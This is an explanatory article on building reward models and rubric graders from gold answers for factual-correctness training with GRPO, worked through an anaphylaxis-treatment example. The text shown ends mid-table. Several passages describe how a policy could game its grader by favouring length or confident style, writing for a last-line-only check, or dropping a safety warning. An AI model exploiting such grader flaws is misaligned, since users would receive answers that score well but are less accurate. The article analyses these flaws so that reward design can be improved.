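# Training reward models on gold answers for factual correctness in GRPO

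## What gold answers, reward models and GRPO are

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. It first learns to continue an enormous body of ordinary text, and then to imitate good answers to questions. The next stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

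Scoring answers for factual correctness requires a standard of what is correct. One such standard is a set of gold answers, one for each training question, that its creators accept as correct. Developers can use each gold answer whole or break it into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that an answer either meets or fails.

In each round of training, the software draws a question, and the policy (the model being trained) writes several answers, which differ because the policy picks each token partly at random. A grader gives each answer a numerical reward. An update to the policy's parameters then makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so. The policy has no access to the gold answer, which affects training only through the reward. A fact the grader misses therefore has no effect on training, and an error it misses is rewarded as much as a correct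 statement.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one way of doing the update, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models. It came out of work on mathematics, where a program can often check the final answer, but answers to factual questions are harder to grade.

### Why not simply ask people which answer is better?

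The older way to build a grader uses human preferences. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. This works well for qualities that a reader can see on the page. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify. In one of its examples, two models continue the sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only the first stage of training, gives George W. Bush and then runs on into stray material about treaties and calendars. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had the later stages, gives the same name in two tidy sentences. The later training changed the form of the answer, but the base model could already produce the correct name.

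Raters often cannot tell whether an answer is true just by reading it. A rater who does not know how doctors treat an allergic reaction can still see which answer is longer, which has headings and bullet points, and which sounds more confident. If these features influence raters' choices, the reward model learns to favor them, and the policy then learns to produce them. Lambert lists length bias among the method's known problems and calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions that trained annotators had marked carefully.

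A gold answer makes the grader's job easier because the grader only has to decide whether two pieces of text make the same claim, rather than whether a medical claim, for example, is true. A person with no medical training could usually make that comparison. Somebody still has to get the gold answer right, however, and the comparison cannot check claims that the gold answer does not mention.

### An example: treating anaphylaxis

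Take the question "How is anaphylaxis first treated?" Anaphylaxis is a serious allergic reaction that usually comes on fast and can kill. Suppose that the gold answer consists of four facts, each worth a quarter of a point:

- the drug is adrenaline;
- it goes into muscle;
- the place is the outer thigh;
- a second dose follows after five minutes if there is no improvement.

Resuscitation Council UK's *First aid guidelines* contain all four. For clinicians, *Special circumstances Guidelines* (Deakin, Benson Clarke and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving intramuscular adrenaline at first suspicion and repeating it if the patient does not improve within five minutes. It does not name the injection site, but Resuscitation Council UK's *Emergency treatment of anaphylaxis* (2021) specifies the anterolateral thigh (the front and outer side). The 2021 guideline had a review date of May 2026.

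The gold answer is therefore sound, but it does not cover all of current practice. Anaphylaxis UK's patient poster *What to do in an emergency* (2025) lists a nasal adrenaline spray alongside the auto-injector, so a correct answer about the spray would lose the points for muscle and thigh. The poster also tells people to call 999 and lay the patient flat, but the four-fact rubric gives no points for this advice.

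Now suppose that the policy writes four answers.

| Answer | Gold facts present | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Inject adrenaline into the muscle of the outer thigh, and repeat after five minutes if there is no improvement." | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |
| B. "Inject adrenaline into the muscle of the outer thigh straight away." | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| C. "Give adrenaline as soon as possible." | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| D. "Give an antihistamine tablet and wait for the swelling to go down." | 0 of 4 | 0 |

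Answer D is dangerous as well as incomplete, since Resuscitation Council UK treats antihistamines as a third-line measure and advises against using them for breathing or circulation problems in the initial emergency. The rubric can't account for this danger, so D scores zero, the same as a blank answer.

### Three graders that often go by one name

The rewards in the table work only if the grader can recognise each fact however it is worded. Three different kinds of grader could do this, and papers do not always distinguish between them.

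An exact-match rule checks whether the policy's answer and the gold answer are the same string of characters, perhaps after standardizing capitals and punctuation. It takes almost no compute and doesn't favor long or confident prose. It works well when the answer is a number, a date or a name, but on the anaphylaxis question it would give answer A zero unless A repeated the gold answer word for word. A looser rule that searches for the word "adrenaline" would miss "epinephrine", the American name for the same drug, and would reward "never give adrenaline".

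A trained reward model is a neural network that developers have trained on labelled or compared answers, often a language model with its last layer changed to output a number. It can handle paraphrased answers, and it may or may not receive the gold answer when it scores. *DeepSeekMath* used a rule to label answers by their correctness, then trained the reward model on those labels. The reward model scored new answers from only the question and the answer, so during GRPO training the standard of correctness affected the reward only through what the model had learned from the labels.

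The third device is a prompted judge, a general language model that has not been trained for the task but is given the question, the policy's answer, the gold answer or rubric, and grading instructions. It would probably accept "EpiPen in the side of the leg" as a match for three of the four facts, which no simple rule would. It can also misread, and running it takes a lot of compute. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so one pass over the questions produces about 9.2 million answers to grade.

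Part of the confusion comes from the term "reward model". Lambert covers prompted judges in the chapter on reward models, under the name "generative reward modeling", and other writers use the term for anything that outputs a reward. The distinction matters because a trained reward model's good test results are little evidence of how well a prompted judge with a rubric would do, and a successful training run that used exact match on short answers is little evidence about either.

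### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

GRPO begins by sampling a group of $G$ answers to one question from the current policy. In the example $G$ is 4. The grader scores them, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage measures how far an answer's reward is above or below its group's average. The four rewards in the table average 0.5, so the differences from the mean are 0.5, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference, here about 0.395. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.26 for A, 0.63 for B, −0.63 for C and −1.26 for D.

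This calculation follows *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which divides the sum of squares by $G$ and adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are identical. Software that divides by $G-1$ instead would give 1.10 and 0.55. For a fixed group size, the choice of divisor only rescales every advantage by the same factor, and with 64 answers the difference is under 1%.

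Answer C is true and contains the most important of the four facts, but its advantage is negative because the group happened to include two better answers. If the other three had all resembled D, C would have scored highest and GRPO would have reinforced it.

The next step is the update. For token $t$ of answer $i$, let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability that the policy now gives that token, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. GRPO computes for each token the quantity

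$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

GRPO averages this quantity over the tokens of each answer, then over the $G$ answers and the questions in the batch, and adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the result.

Without the clip and the last term, only $\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i$ remains. Training increases it by raising the probability of tokens in answers with positive advantages and lowering the probability of tokens in answers with negative ones. *FIPO* (2026) points out that every token in an answer gets the same credit, regardless of what each step contributed to the result. Training therefore pushes the probability of the word "adrenaline" up in A and B and down in C. Averaging within each answer first gives every answer equal weight, so a token in a short answer gets more weight than a token in a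 long one.

The clip limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. The constant $\varepsilon$ is small, typically 0.2. Suppose a token in answer A had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote it. The update pushes that probability up until it reaches 0.36, a ratio of 1.2, after which the token contributes no further push. For a token in answer D with the same starting probability, the downward push stops at 0.24. The limit works in one direction only, so if other updates have lowered the probability of the token in answer A to, say, 0.20, the upward push still applies in full.

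Clipping has an effect only when training makes several updates from one batch, because at the first update the old and new probabilities are equal and every ratio is 1. The original *DeepSeekMath* run made a single update per batch, so clipping should have had little or no effect.

The last term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Its size depends on $q$, the probability that the starting model gives the token divided by the probability that the policy gives it:

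$$D_{i,t} = q - \log q - 1$$

When the two models give a token the same probability, $q$ is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the policy gives the token twice the probability that the starting model does, $q$ is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19 before multiplication by the weight $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ at 0.04. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near text that the grader can score sensibly, and so to limit over-optimisation, in which the training score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, many implementations drop the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero.

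In its original trial, GRPO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. *DeepSeekMath* also reports that when the model answered each question many times, training made the majority answer correct more often but did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was right. The paper tentatively concludes that training made correct answers more dependable where the model could already produce them, and did not add much fundamental ability. This result comes from one model on two benchmarks, and the paper suggests that its simple way of sampling answers may be partly responsible. It is still an early reason for caution about using GRPO to teach facts.

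### How GRPO differs from PPO and DPO

GRPO modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and keeps its clip. Unlike GRPO, PPO compares the reward with the prediction of a second network, the value network, which is trained to predict from each point in an answer how much reward the whole answer will receive. A token has a positive advantage if the outcome is better than predicted. Tokens in the same answer can therefore have different advantages in PPO, but not in GRPO.

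The value network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a great deal of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the grader typically gives one reward at the end of the answer, and the network must be trained from this to make a prediction at every earlier token. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average reward. This requires many answers to each question, and Lambert notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per question than PPO. PPO for language models traditionally subtracts the drift penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO keeps it separate, so GRPO's advantages depend only on the grader's scores.

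Direct preference optimisation (DPO) departs further from this scheme. It has no separate reward model and, in its standard form, samples no new answers during training. It learns from a fixed collection of pairs, each with a preferred answer $o^+$ and a rejected answer $o^-$, by reducing

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o^-)}\right]\right)$$

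where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the policy should favour the preferred answer over the rejected one by more than the starting model did. A developer could build such pairs from gold answers, for instance A over C. But the pair records only which answer won. "A over B" and "A over D" look alike to DPO, although B lacks one fact and D lacks all four. And if the policy later falls into some new error, no pair in the collection will contain it.

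*DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence that fresh answers matter. It tested a simpler method, which imitates correct answers and discards the rest, once with answers from the original model and once with answers from the model as it changed during training. The two versions performed similarly early on, but the one with fresh answers was clearly better later. GRPO did better than both. The experiment used a 1.3-billion-parameter model and two mathematics benchmarks. Because the simpler method is not DPO, the results support the general point about stale data more than any ranking of GRPO against DPO.

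People sometimes call GRPO a form of preference optimisation, which is loosely true. It needs no human preferences or pairs, but it compares answers within a group, making those that score above the average more probable and those below it less probable. *DeepSeekMath* gives this as a reason why GRPO suits reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. A score against a gold answer also has an absolute meaning. For example, a reward of 0.75 means that the answer contains three of the four facts. GRPO discards that meaning when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation. Under a finer rubric, four poor answers with rewards of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 would receive exactly the same advantages as A, B, C and D. GRPO would reinforce the best of them just as strongly, even though it lacks more than half of the gold answer.

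## How gold answers and rubrics become a reward model

GRPO needs one number for each answer and uses it the same way wherever it comes from, so the standard of correctness depends on how developers build the grader. They can use gold answers only to make the grader's training examples, in which case the finished grader scores each answer using only the question. They can also give the grader the gold answer each time it scores, or a rubric that a language model has written from the gold answer.

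A grader that doesn't see the gold answer can check facts only against the knowledge of medicine, history or chemistry stored in its parameters. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) liken judging without a gold answer to finding the first mistake in a response, and consider it easier to compare the response with a gold answer.

### Pairs of better and worse answers

One recipe keeps the method of preference training but lets accuracy decide which answer wins. Developers take a gold answer, or an answer that an expert has approved, and pair it with a less accurate answer to the same question. The reward model scores the two answers separately. Write $r(x,y)$ for the number it gives to answer $y$ on question $x$, with $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. Training reduces the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from two statisticians who published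 on paired comparisons in 1952:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

As in the DPO formula, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model first scores answer A (all four anaphylaxis facts) at 0.5 and answer B (no second dose) at 1.0. The difference is −0.5 and the loss is about 0.97. If training moves the scores to 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B, the loss falls to about 0.20.

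The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. This means you can't tell from a score of 2.0 alone how correct an answer is. That does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each score anyway.

A reward model of this kind normally scores an answer without seeing the gold answer, so it must have learned every fact it is supposed to check. A training pair about anaphylaxis could teach it to prefer the thigh to the buttock as the injection site, but not where to inject a vaccine. One such model is GRM-LLaMA-3B, trained on about 80,000 examples, which *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang et al., 2025) used as one of several graders in its GRPO runs.

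The choice of rejected answers determines which errors the reward model learns to detect. If every rejected answer about anaphylaxis resembles D, which recommends an antihistamine, the model can reduce its loss by favouring any answer that contains the word "adrenaline", and it may score C almost as high as A. To make the model sensitive to the injection site, developers need a rejected answer that names the wrong site but otherwise resembles the gold answer as closely as possible. If the rejected answers are also shorter, as they would be if an editor produced them only by deleting facts, the model can learn to reward length instead.

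In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a way to make controlled edits to ideal answers. They started with HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, 4,203 of which come with an ideal answer vetted by licensed clinicians. For each of these, OpenAI's o3 model planned how to make the answer worse, wrote the worse version and listed the passages it had added and removed. The instructions allowed o3 to introduce subtle inaccuracies, leave out important information, replace specific advice with generalities, remove warnings, disorganise the text or make the tone less kind. After manual screening, 3,027 pairs of ideal and worsened answers remained.

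The team used these pairs to test prompted judges and did not train a reward model on them, but the same method could produce training data. In answer A, one edit might move the injection to the upper arm and another might drop the second dose. A third might keep all four facts but make the wording brusque, and that pair would train a reward model to judge tone instead of medical accuracy. Developers who want a reward model for factual correctness would have to keep only the pairs whose edits change accuracy or completeness. The lists of added and removed passages would make those pairs easier to identify.

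Edited answers contain only the errors that a person or model thought to introduce. In 2023 and 2024, researchers also built pairs by ranking a model's own answers by factuality, so that the errors were ones the model actually makes. Fact-RLHF, the method used to train the image question-answering model LLaVA-RLHF (2023), also gave the reward model ground-truth information to use while scoring.

### Verdicts on whether an answer matches the gold answer

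Once the gold answer is among the inputs, the grader no longer needs pairs. Each training example can consist of a question $x$, a gold answer $a$, a response $y$ and a verdict $c$, which is 1 if the response matches the gold answer and 0 if it does not. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

$$-\log p_\phi(c \mid x,a,y)$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the probability the grader assigns to the correct verdict. The loss is about 0.11 when this probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, so training pushes the grader towards confident, correct verdicts.

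A larger language model usually supplies the verdicts. Su and colleagues worked with school mathematics questions and with college exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. By their count, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. The gold answers to their mathematics test questions averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on school level, whereas those in GSM8K and MATH are about one word long.

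To make the training set, they took 20,000 questions from each collection and trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on all 40,000 by reinforcement learning. The policy wrote four answers to each question, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked each one against the gold answer, giving 160,000 labelled examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reproduce these verdicts, and kept the 40,000 questions out of all later policy training.

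Experts wrote the gold answers to the examination questions, but only the large model marked the responses, so the small grader learns to imitate it, including its mistakes. Su and colleagues found that the large model agreed closely with GPT-4o, but the two models could both be wrong. They took the responses from a policy during its training because its answers vary in quality and formatting as it improves, which they suggest may make the grader more robust. This also trains the grader on the kind of text it will later score.

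The finished reward model receives the question, the gold answer and only the last non-empty line of the policy's response. It is instructed to accept an exact match and reject anything unclear or incomplete. On the anaphylaxis question it should accept A and reject B, C and D, so an answer with three facts gets the same reward as one with none. If the policy spread answer A over four lines, the reward model would receive only "Repeat after five minutes if there is no improvement", and would probably reject it. Using only the last line makes sense for mathematics, where that line usually holds the result, but is much less suitable for medical advice.

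The team also turned the verdict into a soft score. The grader's output is a single token, and the software can read off the probability of each possible verdict:

$$r=\begin{cases}p_\phi(1\mid x,a,y) & \text{if the verdict is } 1\\ 1-p_\phi(0\mid x,a,y) & \text{if the verdict is } 0\end{cases}$$

Any other output earns zero. The two lines usually give almost the same number. If the grader assigns a probability of 0.8 to "match" and 0.2 to "no match", the reward is 0.8 whichever verdict it produces. The soft score therefore avoids the randomness of the plain binary reward, which would give the same response 1 four times out of five and 0 the rest of the time.

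A soft score of 0.75 here means that the grader estimates about a 75% chance of a complete match. The score does not give partial credit, so an answer with three of the four facts could well score 0.02, because the grader would estimate almost no chance that it is complete.

GRPO can also exaggerate small differences in confidence. Suppose four answers are correct and score 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Their advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, roughly as far apart as those of A and D in the original example. The policy would then learn to write answers that the grader accepts with the most confidence. Su and colleagues did not use GRPO. They standardised rewards over a whole batch rather than over the answers to one question, which should weaken the effect.

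### A smaller grader that reasons first

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a grader with 1.5 billion parameters, about a fifth the size of Su and colleagues' model. The grader takes the question, the gold answer and a short final answer extracted automatically from the policy's response, then writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

The team produced the grader's training data while building a question set. They started with about 5 million instructions from the web, traced them back to their original pages and kept questions with a clear human-written answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then selected about 1 million questions whose short answers looked verifiable. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote eight solutions to each question, and the team dropped any question on which all eight were right or all eight were wrong. After this and other filtering, about 230,000 questions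 remained. To make the grader, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on Gemini's solutions and its verdicts on them. The paper does not give the number of training examples or the loss function. Such fine-tuning normally applies cross-entropy to every token, so the grader would learn to imitate the reasoning as well as the verdict.

Dropping the questions that Gemini always failed removes many broken ones, as the team intended, but it probably also removes sound questions about obscure facts that Gemini lacked. This is a small loss for a project about reasoning, though those questions might be the most useful in the dataset for a project that aims to teach rare facts.

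In one of the paper's examples, the question is how much work it takes to push a box. The gold answer is "4.9 J" and the response is "4.9 N·m". These are equal because a newton-metre of work is a joule, but a rule-based checker rejected the response, while the trained grader accepted it. In another example, the grader rearranged the gold answer to a differential equation into the same form as the response, then wrote "Final Decision: Yes". A grader like this should also treat "epinephrine" and "adrenaline" as the same drug, but it started as a mathematics model, so its medical vocabulary may be unreliable.

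Ma and colleagues used the verdict in GRPO with two adjustments. A response from which the software cannot extract a final answer receives −0.5. A response that passes receives 1 minus a length penalty:

$$0.05 \times \min\big(10,\ |\text{length of gold answer}-\text{length of response's answer}|\big)$$

The penalty is at most half a point. The published rules do not list a reward for answers the grader rejects, but it is presumably zero.

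This makes the length of the gold answer a target. If every answer in a group is correct, only the length penalty distinguishes them, so GRPO reinforces the answers closest in length to the gold one. On the anaphylaxis question, a policy that added "and call 999" to a correct answer could lose points even though the addition is good advice. The rule is a reasonable guard against rambling when the gold answer is a number or a short phrase, but it works poorly when answers with more or less detail than the gold one are also acceptable.

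Written reasoning also takes more computing time, since the grader has to produce many tokens for each answer instead of one. In the runs with Qwen2.5 policies, the team set aside two of the eight GPUs in each machine for the grader. Su and colleagues did not use written reasoning, and they consider it an open question how much a grader needs it just to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

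### Ratings of an answer beside a gold answer

A verdict of match or no match suits short answers, but most long answers are partly right. Li and colleagues trained a grader called PrefBERT on ratings from 1 to 5, each of which describes how good a response is compared with a gold answer. They rescaled each rating $s$ to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r=\frac{s-1}{4}$$

If a rater gave answer B a 4, its target would be 0.75.

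PrefBERT has 150 million parameters, a tenth of the size of Ma and colleagues' grader. It is built on ModernBERT, a model that reads a text and represents it as a list of numbers but does not write. The software joins the gold answer and the response into one string, with a marker between them. ModernBERT turns the string into a vector $\mathbf{h}$, and a final layer with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and bias $b$ converts this into a predicted rating:

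$$\hat r=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}+b)$$

Training minimises the average squared error, $(\hat r-r)^2$, between the predicted score $\hat r$ and the target $r$. If PrefBERT predicts 0.60 for B and the target is 0.75, the squared error is 0.0225. GRPO then uses the prediction as the reward.

PrefBERT's training set has about 19,000 examples from two collections. Prometheus-preference mainly contains long answers rated in ten categories, including emotional intelligence and adaptive communication, while MOCHA rates the overall correctness of answers. Li and colleagues describe the ratings as human. Because the ratings measure different qualities in different examples, a high score from PrefBERT could reflect accuracy or just a well-judged tone. This suited the team, who wanted better open-ended writing and chose test questions on which coherence, conciseness and informativeness mattered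 more than correctness.

PrefBERT does not receive the question. Suppose one user asks "How is anaphylaxis first treated?", another asks "Which drug comes first in anaphylaxis?", and both questions have the same four-fact gold answer. "Adrenaline" is a complete answer to the second question but an incomplete answer to the first. PrefBERT would give it the same score both times because the input would be identical. Developers can avoid this problem by writing gold answers that contain only what the question asks for, but existing gold answers may contain more.

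### Rubrics written from gold answers

A rubric specifies which parts of a gold answer matter, so the grader doesn't have to work that out from the whole answer. Gunjal and colleagues gave a language model each question with its gold answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria. They used GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for a similar number of science questions. The rubrics they released average only 7.5 criteria.

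Each criterion has a short title, a one-sentence description, a weight and one of four labels. "Essential" is for facts or safety checks without which the answer fails, "Important" for key reasoning and completeness, "Optional" for helpful extras, and "Pitfall" for common mistakes or omissions. The instructions describe the gold answer as ideal but not necessarily exhaustive, so the model that writes the rubric may add criteria of its own.

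For the anaphylaxis question, the result might look like the table below. The first four criteria come from the gold answer, and the other three are ones that a language model could add. The weights are the ones the team assigned to the four labels in its experiments. A 1 means the answer meets the criterion.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names adrenaline as the first treatment | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
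| Injects it into muscle | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the outer thigh as the site | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the dose after five minutes if there is no improvement | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advises calling an ambulance | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advises laying the patient flat | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids offering an antihistamine instead of adrenaline | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
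| **Reward** | | | **0.81** | **0.68** | **0.36** | **0** |

The rewards in the last row follow from what the paper calls explicit aggregation. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the software divides the weight of the criteria met by the total weight:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The weights in the example add up to 5.3, and answer A meets criteria worth 4.3, so its reward is 0.81. With a single criterion, "matches the gold answer", the formula reduces to the binary verdict.

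This rubric fixes one fault of the four-fact version, which gave the dangerous answer D the same score as an empty answer. D still scores zero, but an empty answer now scores 0.17 because it doesn't recommend an antihistamine. This doesn't settle whether an empty answer should get any reward.

Pitfalls also need careful wording. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that meeting one adds to the score. However, their instructions for writing rubrics ask for pitfalls that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and give them negative weights. One of the paper's printed rubrics, for a question about treating acidosis with bicarbonate, has a pitfall worded so that an answer meets it by failing to mention the risks of overcorrection. If a developer gave that pitfall a weight of +0.9 and the judge applied it literally, the policy would earn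 points for leaving out the warning.

In implicit aggregation, the judge receives all the criteria at once and gives the whole answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=f_\phi\big(x,y,\{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\big)$$

Here, $f_\phi$ is the judge and the $d_j$ are the criteria with their labels. Implicit aggregation doesn't require anyone to choose numerical weights, but we can't see how the judge weighed one criterion against another. It also needs fewer judgements. The team sampled 16 answers to each question, so with an average of 7.5 criteria, explicit aggregation needs about 120 judgements per question, while implicit aggregation needs 16.

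Both versions use a prompted judge as the grader, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments, rather than a trained reward model. The judge receives the question, the response and the rubric, but not the gold answer. For comparison, Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the gold answer and had it rate each response from 1 to 10.

A rubric drawn from a gold answer can contain much that the gold answer does not. For example, the gold answer to one science question is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria checks that fact. Others call for discussing polarity, solubility constants and "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" copied from the question. With the experimental weights, the fact in the gold answer is worth 1.0 out of 5.3, or about 19% of the reward. The rest depends on what the question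 asks for and what o3-mini treats as a good explanation. If o3-mini gets the chemistry wrong in the rubric, training will reward the same error.

The additions can also be useful. In the anaphylaxis example, they include the advice to call for help, which the four-fact rubric left out. But they don't have the same authority as the facts in the gold answer, since nobody has necessarily checked them. Gold answers also vary in authority, because some came from experts and others from stronger language models.

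### Rubrics written from better and worse answers

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) uses pairs of answers to train one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. A language model receives a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and writes criteria that explain the difference. The criteria are either hard rules, which come directly from the question, or principles, which describe more general qualities. In the paper's example, the task is to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The hard rule is to rewrite the sentence in negative form, and one of the principles is to preserve the original meaning while negating it.

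The same language model then judges the pair again using the rubric. If its verdict disagrees with the original preference, the team discards the rubric. When a question has more than two ranked answers, the rubric must predict at least half of the comparisons correctly, and the team keeps only the pairs it predicts correctly. If the original preference was wrong, a rubric that agrees with it can still pass this filter.

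The resulting collection covers about 35,700 prompts. Liu and colleagues use it to fine-tune two copies of Qwen-3-8B. One learns to write a rubric $R$ from the question alone, and the other learns to give a verdict $\ell$ on a pair of answers. Both use cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(R_t\mid x,R_{<t}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\sum_t \log p_\phi(\ell_t\mid x,y^+,y^-,R,\ell_{<t})$$

The subscript $t$ indexes tokens, $R_{<t}$ and $\ell_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers. At scoring time, the first model writes a rubric or the software retrieves a stored one. The second model then chooses between "A is better" and "B is better".

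On the anaphylaxis question, the rubric would depend on which answers were compared. Comparing A with B could lead to a criterion about the second dose, because they differ only on that fact. Comparing A with D would more likely lead to one about choosing adrenaline over an antihistamine. If none of the compared answers mentioned the injection site, no comparison would suggest a criterion about it.

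After training, the rubric writer no longer has the pair to contrast, and it never receives a gold answer. It can write a criterion requiring an injection into the outer thigh only if its 8 billion parameters already encode that fact. This hardly matters for style and instruction-following, because the question states most of what a good answer must do, but on facts the rubric writer has the same weakness as a reward model that scores from the question alone.

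The labels on the scientific and medical questions are also not gold-standard. Several open models wrote answers, two existing reward models ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked answers formed the pair. A rubric from such a pair explains the two reward models' ranking, but the higher-ranked answer may not be correct. Developers with gold answers could use them to choose the winner instead and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

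GRPO would also need the verdicts converted into a number for each answer. One way would be to compare every pair of answers in the group and score each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. The number of comparisons rises quickly with group size, from 6 for a group of 4 to 120 for a group of 16.

### Graders that are themselves trained with GRPO

A grader that writes its reasoning before the verdict usually learns that reasoning by imitating a larger model, as Ma and colleagues' grader did. It can also be trained with reinforcement learning. Developers collect cases with known correct verdicts, have the grader write several judgements of each case, and reward the judgements that reach the correct verdict. The grader is then the policy, and a simple rule can score its judgements.

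Suppose the grader has to decide whether answer B matches the four-fact gold answer, and the known verdict is "no". It writes four judgements. Three end in "no" and one ends in "yes", so their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO then gives each correct judgement an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. The update makes the reasoning in the correct judgements more probable.

No one has to write example reasoning for the grader to copy. But the reward depends only on the verdict, so a judgement that rejected B because it "fails to mention an antihistamine" would earn the same credit as one that rejected it for leaving out the second dose. Developers also still need known verdicts, which have to come from people, rules or a larger model. Liu and colleagues list several recent projects that have used reinforcement learning to train reward models to reason when comparing answers.

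Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, train a generative reward model with a modified form of GRPO. Its reward compares a preferred line of reasoning $r^+$ with a rejected one $r^-$ and adds a bonus when the preferred one arrives at the known answer $y$:

$$S(x,r^+)-S(x,r^-)+\beta\,\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{Ans}(r^+)=y]$$

$S$ is a second, smaller model that rates reasoning between 0 and 1. It learns from quality scores from people or a teacher model, using a loss that combines predicting each score with ranking better reasoning higher. $\mathrm{Ans}$ extracts the final answer, and the last factor is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus and is unrelated to the drift penalty in GRPO. The known answer affects the reward only through this bonus. If $\beta$ is small, a preferred response with a wrong final answer can still earn a high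 reward because $S$ rates its reasoning well.

Unlike ordinary GRPO, which samples a fresh group, the method uses pairs from a fixed collection. Its main purpose is to save computing time. The model first produces several quick answers, and if at least 80% agree, it outputs the shared answer without further reasoning. Xue and colleagues report that about 58% of their benchmark questions met this threshold. Agreement is a sensible sign that a problem is easy, but weaker evidence that the answer is factually correct, because a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time.

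### The recipes side by side

The table lists the inputs at scoring time. Training uses the same inputs except in OpenRubrics, where the model that first writes the rubrics also receives the two answers and their ranking.

| Recipe | Input when scoring | Label | Loss | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Question and answer | Which of two answers is more accurate | Bradley–Terry | A number that has meaning only in comparison with others |
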